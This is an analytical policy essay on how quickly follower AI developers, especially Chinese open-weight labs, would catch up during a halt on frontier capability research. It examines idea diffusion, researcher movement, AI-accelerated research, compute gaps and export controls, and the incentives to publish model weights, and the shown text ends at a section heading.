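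Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up other developers more than anything else did. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to build a model as capable as GPT-3 or discover the scaling laws behind it. (Scaling laws predict how much a model improves with more compute and data.) The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months.

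Followers can also get a long way with a rough description of a method and the knowledge that the problem can be solved. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperformed earlier programs in late 2020. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the detailed architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's own paper. The academics' program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 percent on the test proteins, compared with 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, and took roughly half as much compute to train.

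Reasoning models spread even faster. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and other companies followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic was able to build reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so these intervals understate its lead.

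Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, described the same pattern at a Beijing summit in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* has a translation. Yao said that once somebody has proved something can be done, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within a few months. They are much less willing to take on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether an approach will work.

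These are all famous successes, so they probably make copying look easier than it is. The research collective EleutherAI set out to replicate GPT-3 and had not succeeded by late 2022.

### What a halt does to the supply of ideas

When a halt begins, the leaders know many things that followers don't. Followers can keep learning these things, but the leaders stop adding new ones. Followers can also still see what existing models do, so they know that any capability up to the public frontier is achievable.

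Nobody outside the leading companies can say how large the stock is. Anthropic evidently thinks it is valuable. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have commercial reasons to do this even if the information were only slightly useful to rivals.

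Followers will probably copy the easiest ideas first. Competitors learned roughly what to aim for from OpenAI's announcement of o1, because anyone could see that the model reasoned at length before answering. They can't see a better way of cleaning training data just by watching a model answer. If most of the remaining secrets are equally hard to observe, the last part of the catch-up will take longer than the simple model implies.

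But copying is getting easier. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. Their success rate rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Reconstructing a secret method without any code is much harder, but a team with today's AI tools might still need less than the seven months that the academics spent on AlphaFold 2.

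Copying also gets cheaper with time. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later. Much of the saving came from better chips, but published methods and free software also helped.

Even a follower that immediately understood a new method would have to train a new model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an example. Leaders normally move further ahead during that time, but in a halt they wouldn't, so training time would delay the follower in reaching their level without creating a new gap.

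Once followers passed the level where the frontier stopped, they would have no demonstrations to guide them. The GPT-3 estimate suggests a delay of roughly six months for one major discovery. The delay might be longer under a halt on all the leading companies, because it would include Google and DeepMind, the developers most likely to have made the discovery next in 2020. But the field is also much larger now, and more people are looking for the next breakthrough.

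The halted companies could slow followers further by keeping their methods private. OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by about four months and DeepMind its Gopher paper by nine, and Rethink Priorities thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. But the companies would also want to share safety research during a halt, and a paper explaining how to control a model often reveals something about how to build it.

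### What followers invent themselves

Chinese developers have made several advances that others now use. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the information a model has to keep about earlier text, so the model needs less memory. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning by removing the second model that older methods typically needed to estimate how good each attempt at a problem was. Instead, the model being trained attempts the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average.

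Moonshot has a similar record. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told the January summit that a training method called Muon had let the company get twice as much out of each token of training data. Muon made training unstable at large scale, so Moonshot developed a fix, QK-Clip, and then trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 without trouble. Yang also said that a later design, Kimi Linear, ran 6 to 10 times as fast as standard attention and did better on long tasks. Yang was describing his own company's products, but Moonshot has published the methods, so other developers can try them.

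Epoch AI found that two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. They wouldn't need so many experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' answers.

Epoch AI nevertheless expects companies with the most compute to make most of the large advances. OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer architecture. Companies with more compute can run more experiments, and some inventions show their full benefit only in very large models. Epoch accepts that a shortage of compute pushes followers to be efficient and to try risky ideas that a company with an enormous training run would avoid, but it doesn't think this outweighs the leaders' advantages.

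Several Chinese researchers agreed with this in January. Yao still considered OpenAI the most likely source of the next major change in approach (EyeShenzhen, 2026). Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20 percent, according to Liu in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, thought the gap might be widening and that open-weight releases made it look smaller than it was, because most of the best American models were closed. Kimi K3, released six months later, might have made them more optimistic. But it improved on known methods and didn't introduce a new approach, so it is weak evidence against Yao's view in particular.

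Epoch AI asked whether followers could overtake leaders who keep working. During a halt, the leaders have stopped, so followers can catch up at any pace. Epoch's argument gives good reason to think that s is below g, the frontier's pace, but little reason to think it is close to zero.

How much followers would slow also depends on the length of the halt. Anthropic points out that fundamentally new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Moonshot and DeepSeek are good at this kind of work. A one-year halt might fall entirely between two breakthroughs, and followers could then advance quite fast on their own. Their progress over a five-year halt would depend much more on whether they could find the next breakthrough.

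Followers' present efficiency may still exaggerate what they could do alone. Interconnects suggests that Chinese companies achieve so much with so little partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing. Others have already paid for the failed experiments, but followers would have to fund their own once they passed the level at which the frontier halted.

Leaders also learn from followers. Epoch AI notes that the large American companies read DeepSeek's papers and can inspect open-weight models. If followers kept publishing during a temporary halt, the leaders could resume with new methods they hadn't had to develop, and would then regain their lead faster than with their old methods alone.

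### Where the researchers would go

Researchers know things that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. Several of the people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI started Anthropic in 2021, and by one outside guess the company had an equally good model after about six months. Few developers without such people matched GPT-3 that quickly.

Researchers now move both from leading AI companies to followers and from followers to leaders. Yao went from OpenAI to Tencent, and others have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI. Leading companies also recruit from weaker competitors and from universities. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably have the best researchers, largely because they pay more. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year. DeepSeek pays junior researchers roughly $100,000 to $200,000, which is about half as much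 even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States.

A halt could make the leading companies less attractive to capability researchers. These companies offer high pay, ample compute and the chance to work on the strongest models, and a halt would remove at least the last. Some researchers would move to safety work, as more than 100 Anthropic employees did in November. Others might stay on the payroll with little to do, or leave for a developer still building stronger models.

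Some opponents of a pause predicted in 2023 that the least safety-minded researchers would go where the work was still legal. They said many wouldn't have to leave home, because a researcher in California could work remotely for a foreign company. An illegal lab could also rent computers abroad to avoid detection, and governments outside the pause might offer money and other support to attract the work. These predictions are plausible, but they were about a policy that nobody had tried.

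The companies' ability to keep their staff would depend partly on local law. California doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so OpenAI and Anthropic would mainly have to pay people to stay. Paying someone not to work for a rival also protects a company less during a halt, because a researcher who spends a year away would still know how to build the world's best models, whereas normally that knowledge would be outdated.

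A rival may need very few of these people. Rethink Priorities estimated that in 2022 a developer with about $10 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 with a team of about four people who had a combined two years of full-time experience training large models. A frontier model in 2026 takes a much larger team, but a few people might still be enough to pass on the most important methods.

In the simple model, researchers who leave do more harm through their later discoveries than through the secrets they take. In the earlier example, followers whose independent pace was half the frontier's reached a danger 12 points above the frozen level after 17.5 months. If new recruits doubled the speed at which followers copy the leaders' methods, the danger would arrive about a month sooner. If the recruits instead raised the followers' independent pace by a quarter, it would arrive more than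 three months sooner. Confidentiality agreements can protect existing secrets but can't stop researchers from having new ideas for a new employer.

How many researchers would leave is the least certain part of this. Yao's move is a single case, and Epoch AI's evidence that Chinese researchers prefer to work in America is partly anecdotal and comes from a period when the American companies were growing quickly. No leading company has stopped capability research, so nobody has seen how researchers react when one does.

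### AI research assistants

The leading companies also have better AI tools, because they can use new models in their own research before anyone else has access. If those models speed up that research, the next ones arrive sooner and speed it up further.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on the size of this effect. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

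With other companies' models included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores for Anthropic's earlier models might be too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic might train less for benchmarks than its competitors do.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The redactions keep outsiders from checking much of the reasoning behind either conclusion.

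Followers see less of this acceleration than the leaders do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Followers' lag behind public models may therefore stay the same while their lag behind the leaders' unreleased models grows.

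Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, has estimated how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through more training compute as well as through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

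pace of new methods ∝ √(research work × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace then takes nine times as much research work, and doubling it takes four times as much. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so they need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that AI may now be multiplying their work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the assumption that compute and research work are equally important.

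A halt to capability research would stop this feedback loop at the leading companies, and so could gain more time than the lag suggests. Suppose the halt begins just as AI doubles the leaders' pace from 2 to 4 points a month. Without a halt, they would reach a danger 12 points above their current level in 3 months. Followers who are 4 months behind, and who don't depend on the frontier at all, would need 10 months at 2 points a month. The halt would delay the danger by 7 months, compared with 4 if the leaders' pace had stayed the same. If the acceleration would have continued to build without the halt, the delay would be longer still.

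Followers would keep most of the tools they have now. In a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research teams, the median employee estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Followers can now get much the same help from Fable 5. A government could try to cut them off with an order like the one the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June, but followers also have strong models of their own that nobody can withdraw.

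By Cotra's reasoning, tools that stop improving would speed up followers' research at first, but the boost would fade as the easier ideas ran out. Suppose that when followers reach the frozen level, frontier-level tools double their pace from 1 to 2 points a month, and half of the extra pace disappears every three months. The danger 12 points higher would then arrive about 8 months later than without a halt, between the earlier results of 5.5 months for a permanent doubling and 11.5 for no doubling.

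The boost would fade less if followers kept building better tools. Once they passed the level at which the frontier halted, their newest models would be the best research assistants available, and they could start the feedback loop that the leaders had stopped. They would probably start it more slowly, since they could run far fewer copies of their models than Anthropic or OpenAI.

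## Whether halted computing power would slow followers or reach them

Followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. A halt would end much of the work the leaders' chips now do. If those chips sat idle, followers would have to catch up using only their own, but if followers could rent them, the halt might speed up their progress.

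### The compute gap and the export controls

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip from 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. All of China had perhaps 2 million, shared among many companies. This total is derived from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the total is uncertain too.

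US export controls are a large part of the reason. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, and foreign factories can't make advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. Huawei is their main domestic supplier. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimated that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, figures that Anthropic has since repeated. The 2026 estimate assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips that year, twice as many as in McGuire's median case, which gives less than 3 percent. In September 2026 Epoch AI also put the ratio below 4 percent, and thought it could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

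Chinese companies can also rent chips. The controls cover sales, and Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* notes that they generally permit Chinese customers to use chips in data centers abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way in Southeast Asia. According to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, the US extended its licensing rules on May 31, 2026 to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. That restricts the subsidiaries' new purchases but wouldn't necessarily stop them from renting chips from other owners. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, still thought in July that they could easily rent them, according to The Decoder.

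Publishing a model's weights helps its developer cope with the shortage of computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 because it had run out of capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, which leaves Moonshot more of its chips for research, especially experiments.

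### Why a fixed level gets cheaper to reach

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can still reach the frozen level, because the compute needed to reach any given level keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that recognizes objects in photographs with 93 percent accuracy. Better methods and cheaper chips cut the cost of training one from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021.

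"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of improvements in computing efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given capability, and the performance effect is that every developer can build something better with the same money. The largest spenders therefore get new capabilities first and stay ahead as long as both effects continue, while others get the same capabilities later.

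Pilz and colleagues also consider what happens when a technology reaches a ceiling and further improvement is impossible or useless. The leaders then gain nothing from better methods, while smaller developers keep getting closer to them. A frontier halt creates such a ceiling by agreement or by law, but only for the companies it binds, so followers can go past it.

### How long a tenfold gap takes to close

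Suppose that the compute needed for the frozen level falls a-fold each year and that a follower's own compute grows b-fold. After t years, the follower has gained a factor of (a × b)^t on the target. It closes a tenfold gap when that factor equals 10, so

catch-up time in years = ln 10 / (ln a + ln b)

With a = 3 and b = 2.5, this is 1.14 years, or about 14 months. With a = 1.5, it is about 21 months. These inputs are assumptions, and the evidence for them is weak.

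The value of b comes from the world market, where the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Followers may not match that rate. In McGuire's median case, the number of AI chips Huawei makes grows 2.5-fold in 2026 but only doubles in 2027.

Estimates of *a* vary much more. The usual figure of 3 covers only pretraining up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5 from METR's measurements of task length, which also reflect improvements in the later stages of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

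The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt. It estimates how much less compute later models need to match a score that another model has already reached, which is what *a* means here. This requirement can fall faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier, since followers can distill the earlier model and know that the goal is achievable. For models from 2023 to 2025, the analysis found reductions of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how it averaged the results. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

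The estimated fall for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. A critic commenting on the full post took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that later models are more likely to have trained for the tests. Reasoning models also need less training compute partly because they use more compute each time they answer. Even so, the critic forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year for one of the scores, so the disagreement was mostly about the method.

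| Yearly fall in compute needs (a) | Basis | Catch-up time if followers' compute grows 2.5-fold a year | Catch-up time if it stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed slowdown in research | 21 months | 68 months |
| 3-fold | Pretraining up to 2023 | 14 months | 25 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 9 months | 12 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 7 months | 9 months |

The faster compute requirements fall, the less it matters whether followers get more chips. A complete freeze on followers' compute would delay them by only two months if requirements fell 20-fold a year, but by nearly four years if requirements fell 1.5-fold a year.

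### Why the measured lag is shorter

Fourteen months is at least twice the measured lag of roughly 3 to 7 months. One reason is that the lag reflects how long the leaders took to make the same progress, and their compute was growing faster. OpenAI's quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With compute growing 4x a year instead of 2.5x, the formula gives 11 months, so followers would need 14 months to make the progress that took the leaders 11.

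But the measured lag is well below 11 months too, so followers must be getting more out of their chips than a tenfold gap suggests. A 4-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 2.3-fold under the same formula and growth rates. Distillation, which Epoch AI thinks can reduce the compute needed several-fold, might explain most of the difference. The leaders also use their compute for more things. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, while a follower only has to match the single best model. If compute needs are actually falling 10-fold a year, a 4-month lag corresponds to a gap of 3.4-fold, and the difference left to explain is smaller.

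Followers that are effectively 2.3-fold behind would catch up in about 5 months. The simple leader-follower model gave a similar figure for followers who could make at least half of their progress alone. The 14-month figure applies to followers with a tenth of the compute and no way of saving compute that the leaders lacked. A halt that took the leading models off the market would move followers partway toward that position.

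### Whether compute needs would keep falling

The formula also assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate after the leaders stop. How much that rate would fall depends on whether finding better methods takes frontier-scale computing power.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow research on training methods in rival countries. Barnett listed 36 pretraining improvements used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could take a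 lot of hardware.

The hardware used to develop a typical improvement has roughly doubled each year, and at that rate the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. The leading Chinese companies could easily afford that. However, Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether an idea still works in a large model. They also leave out closed developers and everything after pretraining, where much recent progress has happened.

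*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less encouraging conclusion for followers. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important improvements from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding estimates from other research. Most of the rest seems to come from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Both changes bring greater benefits in larger training runs. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 6-fold to 26-fold as training compute increased 30-fold.

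If most progress is of this kind, developers with more compute benefit more from each discovery, and progress slows when compute stops growing. Discoveries would also be harder to make with few chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that researchers have to test such a method at many scales to learn how good it is. A method might even look worse than the old one in a small test.

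But the leading Chinese companies already train at a large enough scale to get most of the benefit of the methods that Gundlach and colleagues study. They calculate the large gains for a training run of about 10^22 operations, typical of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 300 times as many for R1. The study's results also depend on a long extrapolation, since none of its experiments used more than about 10^18 operations.

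Researchers might adapt as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found methods suited to ever-larger training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed supply, they might look for methods that work well at a smaller scale. Barnett expects the same under a cap. Followers trying to reach the frozen level with little compute would have good reason to look for such methods.

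Better training data probably matters at least as much as better algorithms. Epoch AI thinks better data, particularly data that other models have written or cleaned, may account for most of the recent efficiency gains. Followers can keep producing such data without the leaders' chips, though they would have no new frontier models to help them.

Compute needs would therefore probably fall more slowly in a halt, because the companies with the most compute for experiments would stop looking for better methods. The needs are unlikely to stop falling altogether, though. If followers' compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they would close a tenfold gap in 9 months if compute needs fell 10-fold a year, and in 14 months if needs fell 3-fold a year. If methods stopped improving completely, closing the gap would take two and a half years.

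### Where the halted chips would go

A halt to capability research would free a lot of computing power. If the other leading companies divided their compute as OpenAI did in 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division had about 3 million H100-equivalents in research and training at the end of that year, about 50% more than all of China had. Some of that computing power would move to safety research, but probably not most of it.

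Chip owners would also help decide what happened to the rest of the halted companies' computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the world's AI compute. Unless the terms of the halt covered the chips, a cloud company could lease them to someone else as soon as its contract allowed.

Leaving the chips idle would give followers nothing, but it would be very expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that is for research, leaving that half idle would waste about $25 billion a year at OpenAI alone. The chips would also lose value, since new chips provide roughly 30 percent more computing per dollar each year.

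In a voluntary halt, the companies would more likely use the chips to serve their existing models. In the year to May 2026, customers wanted more than the companies could supply, and demand from OpenAI and Anthropic helped raise chip rental prices by about 30 percent. More capacity would let the companies lower their prices and win customers from followers. China's six leading AI companies already earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lower prices would also help followers buy more frontier output to train on and more help with their research, but they would get no additional chips.

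The halt would buy the least time if the chips were rented to followers. Competitors already rent each other compute. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If compute is proportional to spending, MiniMax and Zhipu together had the equivalent of fewer than 120,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so adding a data center that size would more than triple their compute. Tripling a follower's compute would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold and cut the catch-up time from 14 months to 7.

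A government can end a chip rental much more easily than it can take back a sale. Dario Amodei made this point in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, saying that the owner can cut off a tenant immediately, while a company that has bought the chips can train one model after another. But cutting off a tenant doesn't undo a training run the tenant has finished, and a follower needs only one successful run to publish a model. Amodei also thought rentals to Chinese companies would eventually have to stop, at least on a large scale.

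Sales could be larger still. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced it would allow exports of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing power as an H100. McGuire calculated the effect of selling China three million of them in 2026. On the estimate above, that would multiply China's total compute by about 2.5. If Nvidia lost its biggest customers in a halt, it would have a strong reason to ask to sell China more.

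The remaining possibility is to keep the chips running under supervision. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a plan in which governments move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers. Companies could keep serving existing models but couldn't use more than a set amount of compute to train new ones. Rival countries would send inspectors to check each other's compliance. Barnett's last resort, if nobody trusted the monitoring, is for governments to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it.

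An American scheme of this kind would keep the leaders' chips away from followers but would not restrict followers' own chips. An international one would bind followers too, though better training methods would gradually undermine it. Suppose it allows training runs up to a tenth of the size that produced the frozen level. Someone could then reach that level without breaking the limit in 25 months if the computing power needed falls 3-fold a year, or in 12 months if it falls 10-fold (see the table's flat-compute column). To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on better methods, which Barnett thinks necessary for any halt longer than a few months. He also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that AI systems able to do research could improve methods without any large training run.

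### Chip prices and new production

Even if followers got none of the halted chips, the leaders' withdrawal could make other chips cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was rising. If, for illustration, a halt cut rental prices by half, a follower with a fixed budget could rent twice as many chips and close a tenfold gap in 10 months instead of 14. Nobody knows how far prices would fall, and they might hardly move, because serving customers could absorb most of the freed chips.

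Cheaper chips would help followers mainly outside China. Inside China, export controls limit how many advanced chips companies can get at any price. US cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones, and McGuire thinks the main reason is that Chinese companies can't buy enough chips. More money from investors would therefore help a Chinese follower less than permission to import or rent chips would.

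In the longer term, a halt could instead slow followers. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, much of it in expectation of stronger models. If investors came to believe a halt would last, they would order fewer chips, and manufacturers would have less money to develop better ones. Compute would then grow more slowly for followers who rely on foreign chips. Chips already on order would keep arriving for some time, so followers would probably benefit from lower prices before they suffered from lower production.

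Huawei would be less affected, because it can't use foreign chip factories even if they have spare capacity. Its bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A slump in orders for American AI chips would leave memory makers with unsold stock, and more of it might reach Huawei if the controls on memory failed. The Institute for Progress, cited by Feith, estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is only about 1 to 2 percent of America's. Even a large increase would therefore close little of the gap within a year.

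### The stockpile when the leaders restart

If the leaders keep adding chips during a halt, they will have much more computing power when it ends than when it began. Suppose a halt lasts a year, the leaders' compute grows 2.5-fold and methods improve 3-fold, partly because followers keep publishing theirs. The leaders could then immediately begin a training run with 7.5 times the effective compute of the one that produced the frozen level. The halt would have delayed them only by the time that run takes.

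A halt would probably slow the improvement in methods, so the leaders wouldn't recover everything. If methods improved only 1.5-fold during the year, the leaders would restart with half of what they would otherwise have had. They would need about 4 months at their usual pace to make that up, so a one-year halt would delay later capabilities by about that long. If the leaders had also added no chips, the delay would be nearly 10 months. The simple leader-follower model, which assumed that leaders resume at their old pace, overstates the effect of a temporary halt if they keep buying chips during it.

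The jump could be larger if some methods work well only in very large training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, capability on the paper's scale rises with the square of compute as long as unused algorithms remain, so a 2.5-fold increase in chips would raise capability 6.25-fold. People who opposed a pause in 2023 feared that ending it would bring this kind of sudden advance.

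The stockpile would help the leaders recover their lead over followers. In the example with 3-fold better methods, followers who began with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be at three quarters of the frozen level after a year. The leaders would restart at 7.5 times the frozen level, which would put them ten times ahead again. If they had bought no chips, they would be only four times ahead. The leaders therefore have a reason to keep buying chips during a halt, although this makes the halt less effective at delaying more dangerous models.

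Governments could reduce the jump by limiting chip purchases during the halt, or by letting the leaders use only a small share of their compute when they first return to capability research. Followers outside the halt could use their own new chips without such limits. The leaders would also restart somewhat slowly because training on many more chips than before is a difficult engineering problem, and a team that had stopped for a year would be out of practice.

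## Whether open-weight developers would carry on or join the halt

The catch-up times so far assume that followers keep developing stronger models and publish the weights of the best ones, but they might do neither. A company about to take the lead would have different reasons for publishing than one that is behind, and the Chinese government could forbid publication or agree to a halt of its own.

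### Why companies publish weights

Zhipu kept its strongest model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek published R1. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Zhipu's product director, Li Zixuan, on why. He said a company that publishes a good model becomes famous and can then earn money from its hosted service and partnerships. Publishing also gets around distrust, because American customers won't accept a hosted service from a Chinese company but will run downloaded weights on their own machines.

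Adoption also leads to more adoption, because outside developers adapt a published model and attract more users to it. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

A shortage of hardware is another reason, because other companies can host a published model on their own machines. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. The developer needn't give up all the income from outside hosting. Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of outside hosts' revenue, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

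Free models also hurt richer competitors by undercutting their prices. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) includes this among five explanations for the Chinese strategy. Another is that distillation and efficient designs make the models cheap to train, so a company gives away less when it publishes one.

The Chinese state also benefits from open weights, because banks, ministries and the military can run a published model offline on classified data, and no provider can cut them off.

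### How the motives change near the frontier

Most of these motives are strongest for a company that is behind. OpenAI and Google release the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed, and a company catching up to the halted frontier would increasingly be in their position.

A company with the world's best model wouldn't need to give it away to get attention. It could charge a high price for the model, and publishing it would give it to every competitor, including domestic ones. Giving the model away to undercut other companies' prices would make little sense when the company had high prices of its own to protect. Training above the frozen level would also cost more because there would be no stronger model to distill, so the company would have more money to earn back.

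Two motives for publishing would remain. Foreign customers might still distrust a Chinese hosted service, and the hardware shortage would get worse as more people wanted the model. If a follower could rent the halted companies' chips, its shortage would ease and it would have less reason to publish.

Followers therefore have good reasons to publish their weights until they reach roughly the frozen level, and weaker reasons after that. If they acted on these incentives, everyone would still get access to models at the frozen level, but more dangerous capabilities would be more likely to appear first in a closed model.

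### Companies that have changed course

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in July 2024 called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 Meta had discussed abandoning its largest open-weight model, Llama 4 Behemoth, for a closed one, and planned to keep its next generation of models closed. Meta then said it would eventually offer open versions. Meta was not leading the field at the time, so a company may stop releasing its weights well before it reaches the frontier.

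Alibaba has gone back and forth on whether to publish its largest models. It sold Qwen 3 Max and the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as hosted services, then returned to publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8. Chinese media described a dispute inside the company in January 2026 between the technical team, which wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about revenue from the hosted service. Webster thinks business reasons best explain the closed release of Qwen 3.6. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so it has the machines to serve customers and other products to sell them. ByteDance also keeps its Doubao models closed.

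Baidu moved the other way, from a closed strategy to publishing some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Epoch AI reports that Baidu cited DeepSeek's example when it published ERNIE 4.5.

These cases show that companies can reverse their policy within months. They are weaker evidence about what a leading company would do, because none of them was leading when it decided.

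### What a closed follower would change

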